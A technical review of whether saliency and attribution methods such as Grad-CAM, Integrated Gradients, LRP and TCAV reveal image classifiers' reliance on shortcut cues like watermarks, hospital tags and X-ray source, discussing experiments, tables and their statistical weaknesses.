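For example, suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with two positions, an upper value a and a lower value b, and the output is a. The gradient is 1 at the upper position and 0 at the lower one. Grad-CAM averages these to ½ and multiplies the whole feature map by that average, which gives a heatmap with values ½a and ½b. Whatever the layer detects in the lower half appears on the heatmap, even though the output doesn't depend on it. A false alarm can therefore occur without an association in the data or any effect on the output.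 This doesn't explain the results of Adebayo and colleagues, because Grad-CAM was not among the four attribution methods they tested.

### Does structural similarity measure the right thing?

Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows. Two black windows count as a perfect match. A tag-only map is black almost everywhere, so if the tag affects 5% of the windows, a completely black map scores about 0.95 against it without highlighting the tag. The score can therefore depend more on how dark the maps are than on what they highlight.

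Adebayo and colleagues defend their scale by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and unrelated natural images score below 0.005. But saliency maps of the same picture have much more in common than two unrelated images do, whichever networks produced the maps.

The first author's PhD thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), has a more useful baseline. It uses pictures of clothes to compare maps from a network trained on clothes with maps from a network trained on handwritten digits. The table shows the maps' structural similarity and their rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

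| | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.51 |

For the first three methods, the maps' pixel rankings were unrelated, but the maps still had what Adebayo and colleagues would call moderate similarity. The false-alarm scores on the hands fall in or near the same range. The clothes results show that a score of 0.5 can mean very little, though the clothes pictures are small and simple, so the numbers may not apply to X-rays.

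The results lack a comparison between the tag-only map and the normal network's map of the same hand without a tag. If that comparison also scored about 0.5, the false-alarm scores would not show that the normal networks' maps highlighted the tag. The comparison between reliant and normal networks on tagged pictures is easier to interpret because both networks have the same picture and ideal map. It suggests that reliance makes some difference to the maps of hands but little to the maps of dogs.

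The cause-for-concern results have a similar problem. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. This means the reliant and normal networks produced rather different maps for X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown artifact, but only Guided Backprop's score of 0.75 clearly fits that conclusion.

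Two networks can also produce different maps just because their training started from different random weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured this effect by comparing normal networks with each other. Without that baseline, we can't conclude from a low score that anyone could recognise the defect, or from a moderate score that the defect is invisible.

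### TCAV and the ranking of training examples

TCAV, which scores concepts instead of pixels, seemed less prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues tested the three artifacts as concepts, together with six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine. They used 325 pictures for each concept and refitted each concept's direction 100 times. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. The researchers found no sign that it gave false alarms about the artifacts when applied to the normal networks.

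This is consistent with TCAV's failure on the coloured bars, where colour was correlated with the label in training. The normal hand networks had no such correlation to learn, so TCAV passed an easier test. Scores of this kind can fail even that test, as they did on Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer network.

The statistical evidence is also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether two sets of concept scores had different distributions, and their table lists no difference for the false-alarm comparison. By their definition, this would be a false alarm, because normal and reliant networks would have similar scores. But they conclude the opposite in the text, so the test may have compared something else. With so few concepts, failing to find a difference is weak evidence anyway.

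TCAV also did not reveal an artifact unless someone tested for it. The scores for the parts of the hand were not detectably different between networks that relied on the tag and normal networks. ACE, an automatic alternative, divides pictures into segments and uses them as concepts, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

The paper's third kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction. When the test X-ray had the tag, the top-ranked examples for a network that relied on the tag included more tagged X-rays. However, more of them also belonged to the correct class, which is a common sign of a good explanation. Someone who did not know about the tag could therefore trust the defective network more.

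### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations by asking 200 participants to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group heard in advance about possible spurious cues and the other did not. The table gives the median answers.

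| | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Reliant, not warned | Reliant, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people without a warning, and that only TCAV worked for people with one, because only that group's median rating for the reliant network fell below 3. But people who saw TCAV scores after a warning also rated the normal network lower. With or without a warning, the median ratings of the two networks differed by one point for both TCAV and SmoothGrad. Judging by these medians, TCAV made people more suspicious of both networks but didn't help them tell the two apart better than SmoothGrad.

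SmoothGrad's false alarms do not seem to have led people to reject the normal network, which received a median rating of 4 in both groups. This is reassuring only if the participants saw maps of pictures that contained the artifact. People may also pay little attention to the maps. In a separate user study with six kinds of model fault, Adebayo found that participants relied mainly on the model's predictions.

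### The reply: information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the earlier measures were hard to interpret and could not be used to compare different types of explanation. They tested the measures on maps of pure noise. Known-signal detection was 0.965, where 1 is perfect, and the other two measures were both 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between noise images, so the two teams probably scaled their images differently. The noise results confirm that a similarity score means little without a baseline, but since the scaling probably differed, 0.965 cannot serve as the baseline for the hand X-rays.

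Their own method replaces the human user with a classifier:

1. For each artifact, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Compute explanations for many pictures, using a randomly chosen network for each.
3. Train a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to recognise which kind produced an explanation.
4. Test the classifier on new pictures and the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

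A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In theory, the classifier's loss estimates, in bits, how far apart the two distributions of explanations are. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead because the classifier is seldom good enough for that estimate to be reliable.

The method was tested on two sets of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artifact. The next table shows the scores for Integrated Gradients. "Unaffected pictures" have no artifact and come from classes that never had it in training.

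| | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unaffected pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unaffected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and a concept method scored between 0.57 and 0.74. All three types of explanation therefore contained information about which networks were defective, including on pictures without the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot see this information, so their result does not contradict the user study.

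The scores for unaffected pictures are suspiciously high. A correct map of such a picture might look the same for both kinds of network. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal maps on this assumption, and these scored 0.49 for unaffected pictures. Real maps from 3dshapes scored at least 0.98, so the classifier must have used other differences between the networks. For example, training on contaminated pictures might change the overall texture of the maps. Such a difference can reveal that something is wrong with a network, but it may not show which cue the network uses.

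The artifact was also "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose status Cardozo and colleagues already knew, and it was tested on the same artifact. Someone auditing a single network has no such set of networks to learn from.

The score also cannot separate causal effect from correlation, because the networks that relied on the artifact were the only ones trained on data in which it correlated with the label. A more informative test would include networks that were trained on such data but did not rely on the artifact.

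### Later tests

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) comes closer to that. It compared an ordinary image classifier with CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with text. Both had versions trained on chest X-rays with watermarks as shortcuts and versions trained on the real X-rays. The watermarks drastically changed the ordinary classifier's behaviour, and its maps suggested that it used them almost exclusively. CLIP's maps were similar whether or not its training pictures had watermarks. Both models' shortcut data contained the association, so the association alone cannot explain this difference. However, the two models differ in many other ways, which makes it harder to tell what caused the difference.

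That study compared maps by cosine similarity. One advantage of this measure is that areas black in both maps don't affect the score, but it needs a baseline too. For two unrelated maps whose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so their cosine similarity is about 0.75.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a small test that found no false alarms. The test used two networks trained to distinguish cats from cars, one on ordinary photographs and one on photographs in which every car had a white square in the corner. The table shows how often the map's brightest point fell inside the square's position.

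| Network | Test pictures | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The square was new to the first network and easy to see, so novelty and visual prominence don't always produce a strong false alarm. It probably also had a small real effect, since that network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.5% when the square was present. But the test counts only the brightest point, so a map could give the square a fair amount of attribution and still peak elsewhere. The result is therefore compatible with the partial similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured.

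The last row is relevant to unknown artifacts because the maps often pointed to the corner where the square would have been, even when it was absent. That should make a user suspicious. This may have worked better than on the hand X-rays because there were fewer classes. An empty corner identifies the other class when there are only two, as in Google PAIR's fully watermarked training set. The X-rays had five age groups and a tag on one, so a missing tag rules out only that group.

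If a map highlights something unexpected, the user still has to check whether the model relies on it. To find unknown shortcuts, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to locate candidate regions, then intervenes on those regions inside the trained model to see whether its performance changes.

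## A watermark on cats and dogs under three kinds of training data

The 2019 demonstration mentioned in the introduction involved a photographer's tag on pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier, and the other was a neural network. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 80% and 82%.

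On one horse picture, the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over the tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". (Clark and colleagues later called this a horse-versus-car task, but the car came in only for this last test.)

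The edits show that the model relied on the tag. But the tag was also associated with horses and easy to see, so the map could have highlighted it for any of these three reasons, as with the watermarked cats in the introduction.

The neural network is a partial control. Its map of the same picture highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed neither its prediction nor its map. If LRP highlighted whatever stands out, both classifiers' maps should have been bright at the tag. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which could account for the maps' difference at the tag.

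Another of their findings is harder to explain by visual prominence. They grouped the network's maps of aeroplanes by similarity and found that it also used the padding that made the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue and hardly stood out, yet changing it strongly affected the network's output. The padding was also associated with aeroplanes, so this case doesn't separate reliance from association.

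### Three training sets and five hypotheses

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested the prominence explanation with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a pale, translucent logo with some text over the upper part of the pictures and made three versions of the data:

- Confounded: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
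- No watermark: it is on none of them.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They then computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. Their score is the average absolute attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average for the whole picture. A score of 1 means watermark pixels get the same attribution as the average pixel.

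Clark and colleagues set out five hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Expected score of the watermark area |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Much higher in confounded networks than in the other two |
| Suppression | Much higher in balanced networks than in no-watermark ones, but slightly below confounded ones |
| Novelty | High only in no-watermark networks, when the watermark is present |
| Prominence | High whenever the watermark is present, with little difference between networks |
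| None of these | Another pattern, or a mixture |

Under the suppression hypothesis, a network uses the watermark to remove its traces from the animal underneath.

The informativeness hypothesis combines association and reliance, as the usual watermark demonstration does, so high scores in the confounded networks alone could not have distinguished between the two. However, the experiment can show whether either one matters much compared with prominence or novelty.

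### How much did the networks rely on the watermark?

Clark and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Networks trained on | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | No-watermark test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
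| Data without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark predicted the class and much worse when it did not, so they relied on it. Clark and colleagues never reported how far the watermark moved each network's output. They had every test picture with and without the watermark, so they could have calculated this by subtracting one score from the other.

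We can roughly estimate the watermark's effect from the table. Suppose a network's scores for dogs and for cats follow bell curves of equal width, and the watermark adds a fixed amount to the score. For the confounded networks, an AUROC of 0.86 without watermarks and 0.79 on the balanced set then imply that adding the watermark shifts the score about 1.1 times as much as replacing a cat with a dog does, on average. The same assumptions predict an AUROC of 0.93 on the confounded set, close to the measured 0.92.

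The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark had little effect on them. The no-watermark networks are an imperfect control because the unfamiliar mark affected their output too. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 on one watermarked test set and 0.85 on the confounded one. Most marked animals in the confounded set are dogs, so the larger fall there suggests that the mark tended to push the score towards "cat".

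### What the maps highlighted

Clark and colleagues tested Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, the closely related Gradient SHAP, and two versions of LRP. For comparison, they scored an edge filter and the picture's own pixel values, neither of which uses a network. The table shows the average scores for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
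| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the five methods gave the same area values between 0.99 and 1.24. The pattern was similar for dog pictures and in a second experiment that varied the watermark's position.

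The watermark covers 12% of the picture. Integrated Gradients gave it about 23% of the total attribution in the confounded networks and 21% in the balanced ones. That difference is too small for someone looking at a single map to tell a network that depends heavily on the watermark from one that nearly ignores it.

The hospital-tag false alarms may be partly due to the tag being new to the normal networks. Under Integrated Gradients, the watermark scored 2.44 in networks trained without it and 1.72 in networks trained on balanced data, where it was familiar but uninformative. Even in the balanced-data networks, though, the watermark got far more than its share.

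Clark and colleagues conclude that prominence is the main cause, although they don't completely dismiss informativeness and novelty. They base this mainly on how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%.

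This comparison exaggerates the contrast. The 2% to 3% figure pools marked and unmarked pictures, and the large difference between those two groups makes every other source of variation look small. We estimate from the published averages and standard errors that training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among marked pictures alone. The effect of the watermark's presence is also weaker evidence for prominence than it seems, because a method that measured reliance perfectly could also attribute much more to the area when it contained a watermark. The scores of about 1.7 in the balanced networks are better evidence for prominence.

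All five methods scored the watermark highest in the no-watermark networks, then the confounded ones, then the balanced ones. If attribution followed reliance, the AUROC results suggest the order would be confounded, no-watermark, balanced, which matches the observed order in two of the three pairwise comparisons. If it followed the association in the training data, the confounded networks would score highest and the other two equally low. That matches only one comparison, and it doesn't explain why a watermark absent from the training data scored much higher than one that was present but uninformative. These maps are therefore a poor guide to both reliance and correlation.

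### High pixel values or visible marks?

Clark and colleagues use "salience" for both high pixel values and strong local contrast. To separate the two, they reversed the colour coding so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, then trained new networks. The pictures looked the same on a screen, and the AUROC results hardly changed.

The maps changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the area less attribution with the watermark than without it, even in the confounded networks. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal, except in the no-watermark networks, which showed no visible shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

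For Integrated Gradients, the reversal happens because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from a baseline value, here zero. In the usual coding, zero is black, so a pale watermark pixel with a value of 0.9 is far from the baseline. In the reversed coding, the same pixel has a value of 0.1, so its attribution is close to zero however sensitive the network is to it. Each map can be defended as a correct comparison with its own baseline, which is a black picture in the usual coding and a white one in the reversed coding. But a user looking for shortcuts would not expect the number format to hide one.

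Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had found a related problem. When they added a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model, many methods gave different attributions.

For the three methods that reversed, the cause was therefore the watermark's distance from the baseline, not its visual prominence. The watermark stood out equally under both codings, and the edge filter gave identical results for both. Prominence remains a good explanation for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ. The reversal also limits what we can infer from the similarity between the maps and the edge filter, which Clark and colleagues take as support for their conclusion. In the balanced networks, Integrated Gradients scored 1.72 and the edge filter 1.79, but the reversed coding shows that these similar scores have different causes.

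*XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, also found that popular methods often did no significantly better than edge filters or random maps. But like the group's 2021 benchmark, it tested whether methods find features associated with the label, rather than features the model relies on.

### Lightened vehicles and darkened animals

Clark and colleagues' second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation instead of its red, green and blue values. For the confounded data, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

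The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness, with an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded pictures but only 0.64 on balanced ones. Darkness was as strong a cue for an animal as lightness was for a vehicle, so a method that measured reliance should have given the lightness values more attribution in both dark and light pictures.

Four of the five methods gave them more attribution in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, however the network was trained. Multiplying by the input would produce this pattern. The average lightness was 1/3 in darkened pictures and 2/3 in lightened ones, so if the gradients were equal, the attribution would be twice as large in the lightened pictures.

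Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only in the confounded networks, as we would expect from a method that follows either reliance or association. This success is surprising because, according to the theoretical work described earlier, deconvolution mostly recovers parts of the image.

### Which methods does the conclusion cover?

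The title of Clark and colleagues' paper refers to machine learning explanations in general, but the five methods they tested are a narrow selection. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the input. LRP-ε does nearly the same, and Adebayo and colleagues note that it equals the gradient times the input in some common networks. This shared multiplication could explain much of the agreement among the three methods.

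Multiplying a network's gradients by the pixel values would give the watermark a score of about 1.40 even if the network were equally sensitive to every pixel. Integrated Gradients gave the watermark a score of 1.72 in the balanced networks, so multiplication alone could account for more than half of the excess over 1.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. With the multiplication, the maps still showed the structure of the picture. Without it, they looked random from the third step onwards, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high. Clark and colleagues did not test the version without the multiplication.

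They also took absolute values, which discards the signs of the attributions. Suppose ten watermark pixels each have an attribution of +0.1 in one network, while in another five have +0.1 and five have −0.1. The average absolute value is 0.1 in both, but the totals are 1 and 0. The signed attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to a difference in output, so it would have been more natural to compare their total over the watermark with the mark's effect on the network.

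The study did not include plain gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Occlusion could have measured reliance exactly for these pictures, since replacing the watermark with the original pixels is the intervention that defines reliance. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave no false alarms in the textbook experiment with cats and cars. That test was looser, but it gives some reason to think that other methods would do better.

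All the watermark networks also had the same small architecture. Clark and colleagues chose their LRP settings partly to match the 2019 horse study. In that study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used those αβ settings for the neural network, whose map did not highlight the visible tag. The map that did highlight it came from the Fisher vector model, for which they used other rules. With the same αβ settings as the horse network, maps from the watermark networks gave the watermark up to three times its share. There are several possible reasons for the difference, since the horse tag was much smaller and the horse network had first learned from a larger and more varied collection of photographs. Whatever the reason, a prominent mark is not always highlighted in a network's map.

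### Randomising the weights

Clark and colleagues varied the training data and compared the resulting maps. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had made a more drastic comparison, between a trained network and one with random weights. Two of the 2018 results help explain the watermark maps.

The first concerns the signs of the attribution values. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 steps, starting from the top layer. The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after several steps. The ranking of the pixels also remained similar to the original if they ignored signs, but with signs included, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A comparison of absolute values can therefore miss a large difference between two networks.

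The second is a derivation showing that even a plain gradient can highlight edges. Take a network with a single 3-by-3 filter w. It applies the filter at every position in the picture, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, which changes the gradient. The edge can therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random. The gradient correctly describes how the output responds to a tiny change there, but the pattern tells us little about what the network has learned. Dropping the multiplication by the input would thus remove one source of prominence but not all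 of them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using such tests to rank methods. A method that returned random noise would do extremely well, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. Plain gradients are noisy, and the noise may explain some of their success in these tests.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should often stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, even when the upper layers are randomised. In some networks, extra connections also carry signals past each layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. When they did this to ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

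They covered parts of a picture and checked whether each method's map predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. By this standard, a method that fails the random-weights test can still be useful. But the objects that determine the label in ordinary photographs are often prominent, so a method that highlighted prominent things could do well without using much information from the network. The argument about lower layers also doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer.

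Researchers still use the test, some of them with these objections in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers and omits structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers and finds that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, rank the pixels almost exactly as before. Some similarity is expected because the lower layers keep their trained weights. But if a network detects a watermark in its lower layers, the last layers may determine whether the watermark affects the answer, and a map that hardly changes when those layers change could not show whether it does.

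Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A random network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, so a method can pass the tests without correctly reporting reliance on any particular cue. Comparing two trained networks that differ in how much they rely on the same object is more informative. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) does this with a "model contrast score", which is the attribution an object gets in a network trained to recognise it minus the attribution it gets in a network for which it is irrelevant. A method can't get a high score by highlighting the object in both networks.

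### Changing the task instead of the network

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of pictures biased the 2018 results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map of a random network may highlight it, as a correct map of a trained network should. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

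Yona and Greenfeld draw this as a causal graph. The task determines what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on, and the network and the picture together determine the map. A second path therefore connects the network to the map, running back through the task and then through the picture. They call this confounding and propose averaging the comparison over several tasks.

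Adebayo and colleagues kept the task and the picture the same when they swapped the trained weights for random ones, so confounding isn't quite the right word. Their result is a valid measurement for that task, but Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that it doesn't hold for other tasks.

In one experiment, a network learned to recognise which pictures of digits had their bottom half deleted. On a complete digit, Guided Backprop's map of this network clearly differed from its map of a random network. In another experiment, some of the digit pictures also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

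Pairs of photographs gave similar results. A picture might show an espresso beside a baboon, where the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and a network not trained on this task highlighted both objects.

These results are direct evidence against the idea that maps show only what is visually prominent, because both digit networks received the same pictures but their maps differed. The evidence is mainly example pictures, and it doesn't separate a network's reliance on an object from that object's association with the labels, since each network relied on the object that determined its labels. The task was also to choose between two separate objects, which is easier than detecting that a network has stopped relying on a watermark.

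### Do maps depend on the prediction?

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison from pairs of networks to 30,000 networks. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters, and were trained on four common image datasets. They shared an architecture and random seed but differed in randomly chosen settings such as the optimiser, which controls how training adjusts the weights.

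For each picture, Karimi and colleagues estimated how much changing a setting altered the prediction and the map, then measured the correlation between the two effects. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. As an ideal, they used an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which gives a perfect correlation.

The correlation for gradients and Integrated Gradients generally rose with the networks' accuracy but remained moderate. It fell in the most accurate 1% of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

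Karimi and colleagues also measured how much of a setting's effect on the map passed through the prediction. They shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps for the shuffled predictions, and checked how much of the correlation remained. The gap between the four methods and the ideal was largest in the most accurate networks. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction. Karimi and colleagues consider this worrying, because accurate networks are the ones people are likely to use.

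But repeating the prediction is a poor ideal for an explanation. In the two-model example, models A and B both output 1 when the signal and the cue are present, and a correct explanation credits the cue in A but not in B. By Karimi and colleagues' standard, this difference would count against the method, because the map changed while the prediction did not. More accurate networks make more similar predictions but may still rely on different features, so even a method that reported reliance perfectly could move away from this ideal as accuracy rises.

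The differences between the maps may instead come from noise, or from details of the weights that have little to do with any cue. Testing this would require changing a cue in the picture and checking whether networks with different maps also respond differently. Karimi and colleagues changed the training settings but not the pictures, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

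## Chest X-rays from two hospitals: same data, different reliance

In the watermark study, the networks that relied most on the watermark had also trained on data in which it predicted the label. Another design trains every network on the same data, so the association between the cue and the label is constant. Researchers train some networks normally and others with a method that discourages use of the cue, then compare the maps. The maps should change whenever reliance does if they follow reliance, but stay the same if they follow the association.

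*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used this design to test networks that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from two public collections, PadChest from Spain and NIH from the United States. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The test set reversed this, so a network that classified patients by hospital would get most of them wrong.

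Earlier research had found that networks trained on these collections often gave importance to the patient's shoulder, so Viviano and colleagues drew a circle around the middle of the image and treated everything outside it as irrelevant.

### Five ways to discourage use of the border

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the circle in every training picture. The network sees intact pictures only in the test.
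- ActDiff runs each picture through the network with and without the shuffling, and penalises the distance between the two sets of activations in a late layer, ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell from those activations whether the border was shuffled, and trains the main network to prevent this.
- GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises its size outside the circle.
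- Right for the Right Reasons does the same with the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes.

The maps were lightly smoothed gradients. To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of its brightest pixels as the circle contained. They then divided the number of pixels that were both selected and inside the circle by the number that were selected, inside the circle, or both. The score is 1 if all the selected pixels lie inside the circle. Randomly chosen pixels would score higher with a larger circle. If the circle touched all four edges, it would cover 79% of the picture, and randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.65.

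They repeated the experiment with pneumonia as the disease and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) as the cue. The relevant areas were now boxes marking the pneumonia, much smaller than the circle. The table shows the average and standard deviation over ten networks. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Hospital: AUROC | Hospital: overlap | Beam: AUROC | Beam: overlap |
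|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
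| Ordinary, data without the correlation | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |

On the hospital task, ActDiff greatly changed the maps but raised the AUROC only slightly, while masked training raised the AUROC more without changing the overlap. On the beam task, ActDiff had the best AUROC with almost no change in overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubted whether saliency maps can diagnose a network that has overfitted to its training data.

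### Does accuracy measure reliance?

The AUROC depends on how well a network recognises the disease as well as on how much it relies on the hospital cue, so these results don't show that the maps fail to follow reliance. Suppose a network's score is 2 points higher for sick patients and 1 point higher for PadChest patients, with random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC on the reversed test set is 0.79. If the difference between sick and healthy patients shrinks to 1.5 points, the AUROC falls to 0.68, although the network relies on the hospital as much as before. This drop is larger than the change that masked training produced.

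Methods that discourage shortcuts can also weaken a model's use of valid features. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studied several penalties on the weights of a linear model. A common one, which penalises squared weights, reduces the weight on a shortcut but can also reduce the weights on valid features that the model needs. On the beam task, masked training scored only 0.50 even when the beam was unrelated to pneumonia, so those networks had learned almost nothing about the disease. This is possibly because only the pictures with pneumonia had boxes, so the shuffling may have revealed the label during training.

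On the beam task, the ordinary networks' AUROC of 0.20 means that they usually ranked patients the wrong way round, as they would if they followed the beam. GradMask's 0.49 is useless for diagnosis, but it suggests that the networks trained with it relied on the beam much less. Their overlap also rose, from 0.13 to 0.22. This is roughly what we would expect if maps change with reliance, though Viviano and colleagues count it as a mismatch between maps and generalisation.

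The differences in AUROC on the hospital task are uncertain because results vary between networks. Masked training's gain of 0.07 is only about two standard errors, and ActDiff's gain of 0.03 is less than that. The change in the maps is well established, since ActDiff's gain of 0.18 in overlap is more than ten standard errors. Viviano and colleagues also chose each method's settings and stopping point using validation data with the reversed correlation, which may have favoured networks that relied less on the hospital, even under ordinary training.

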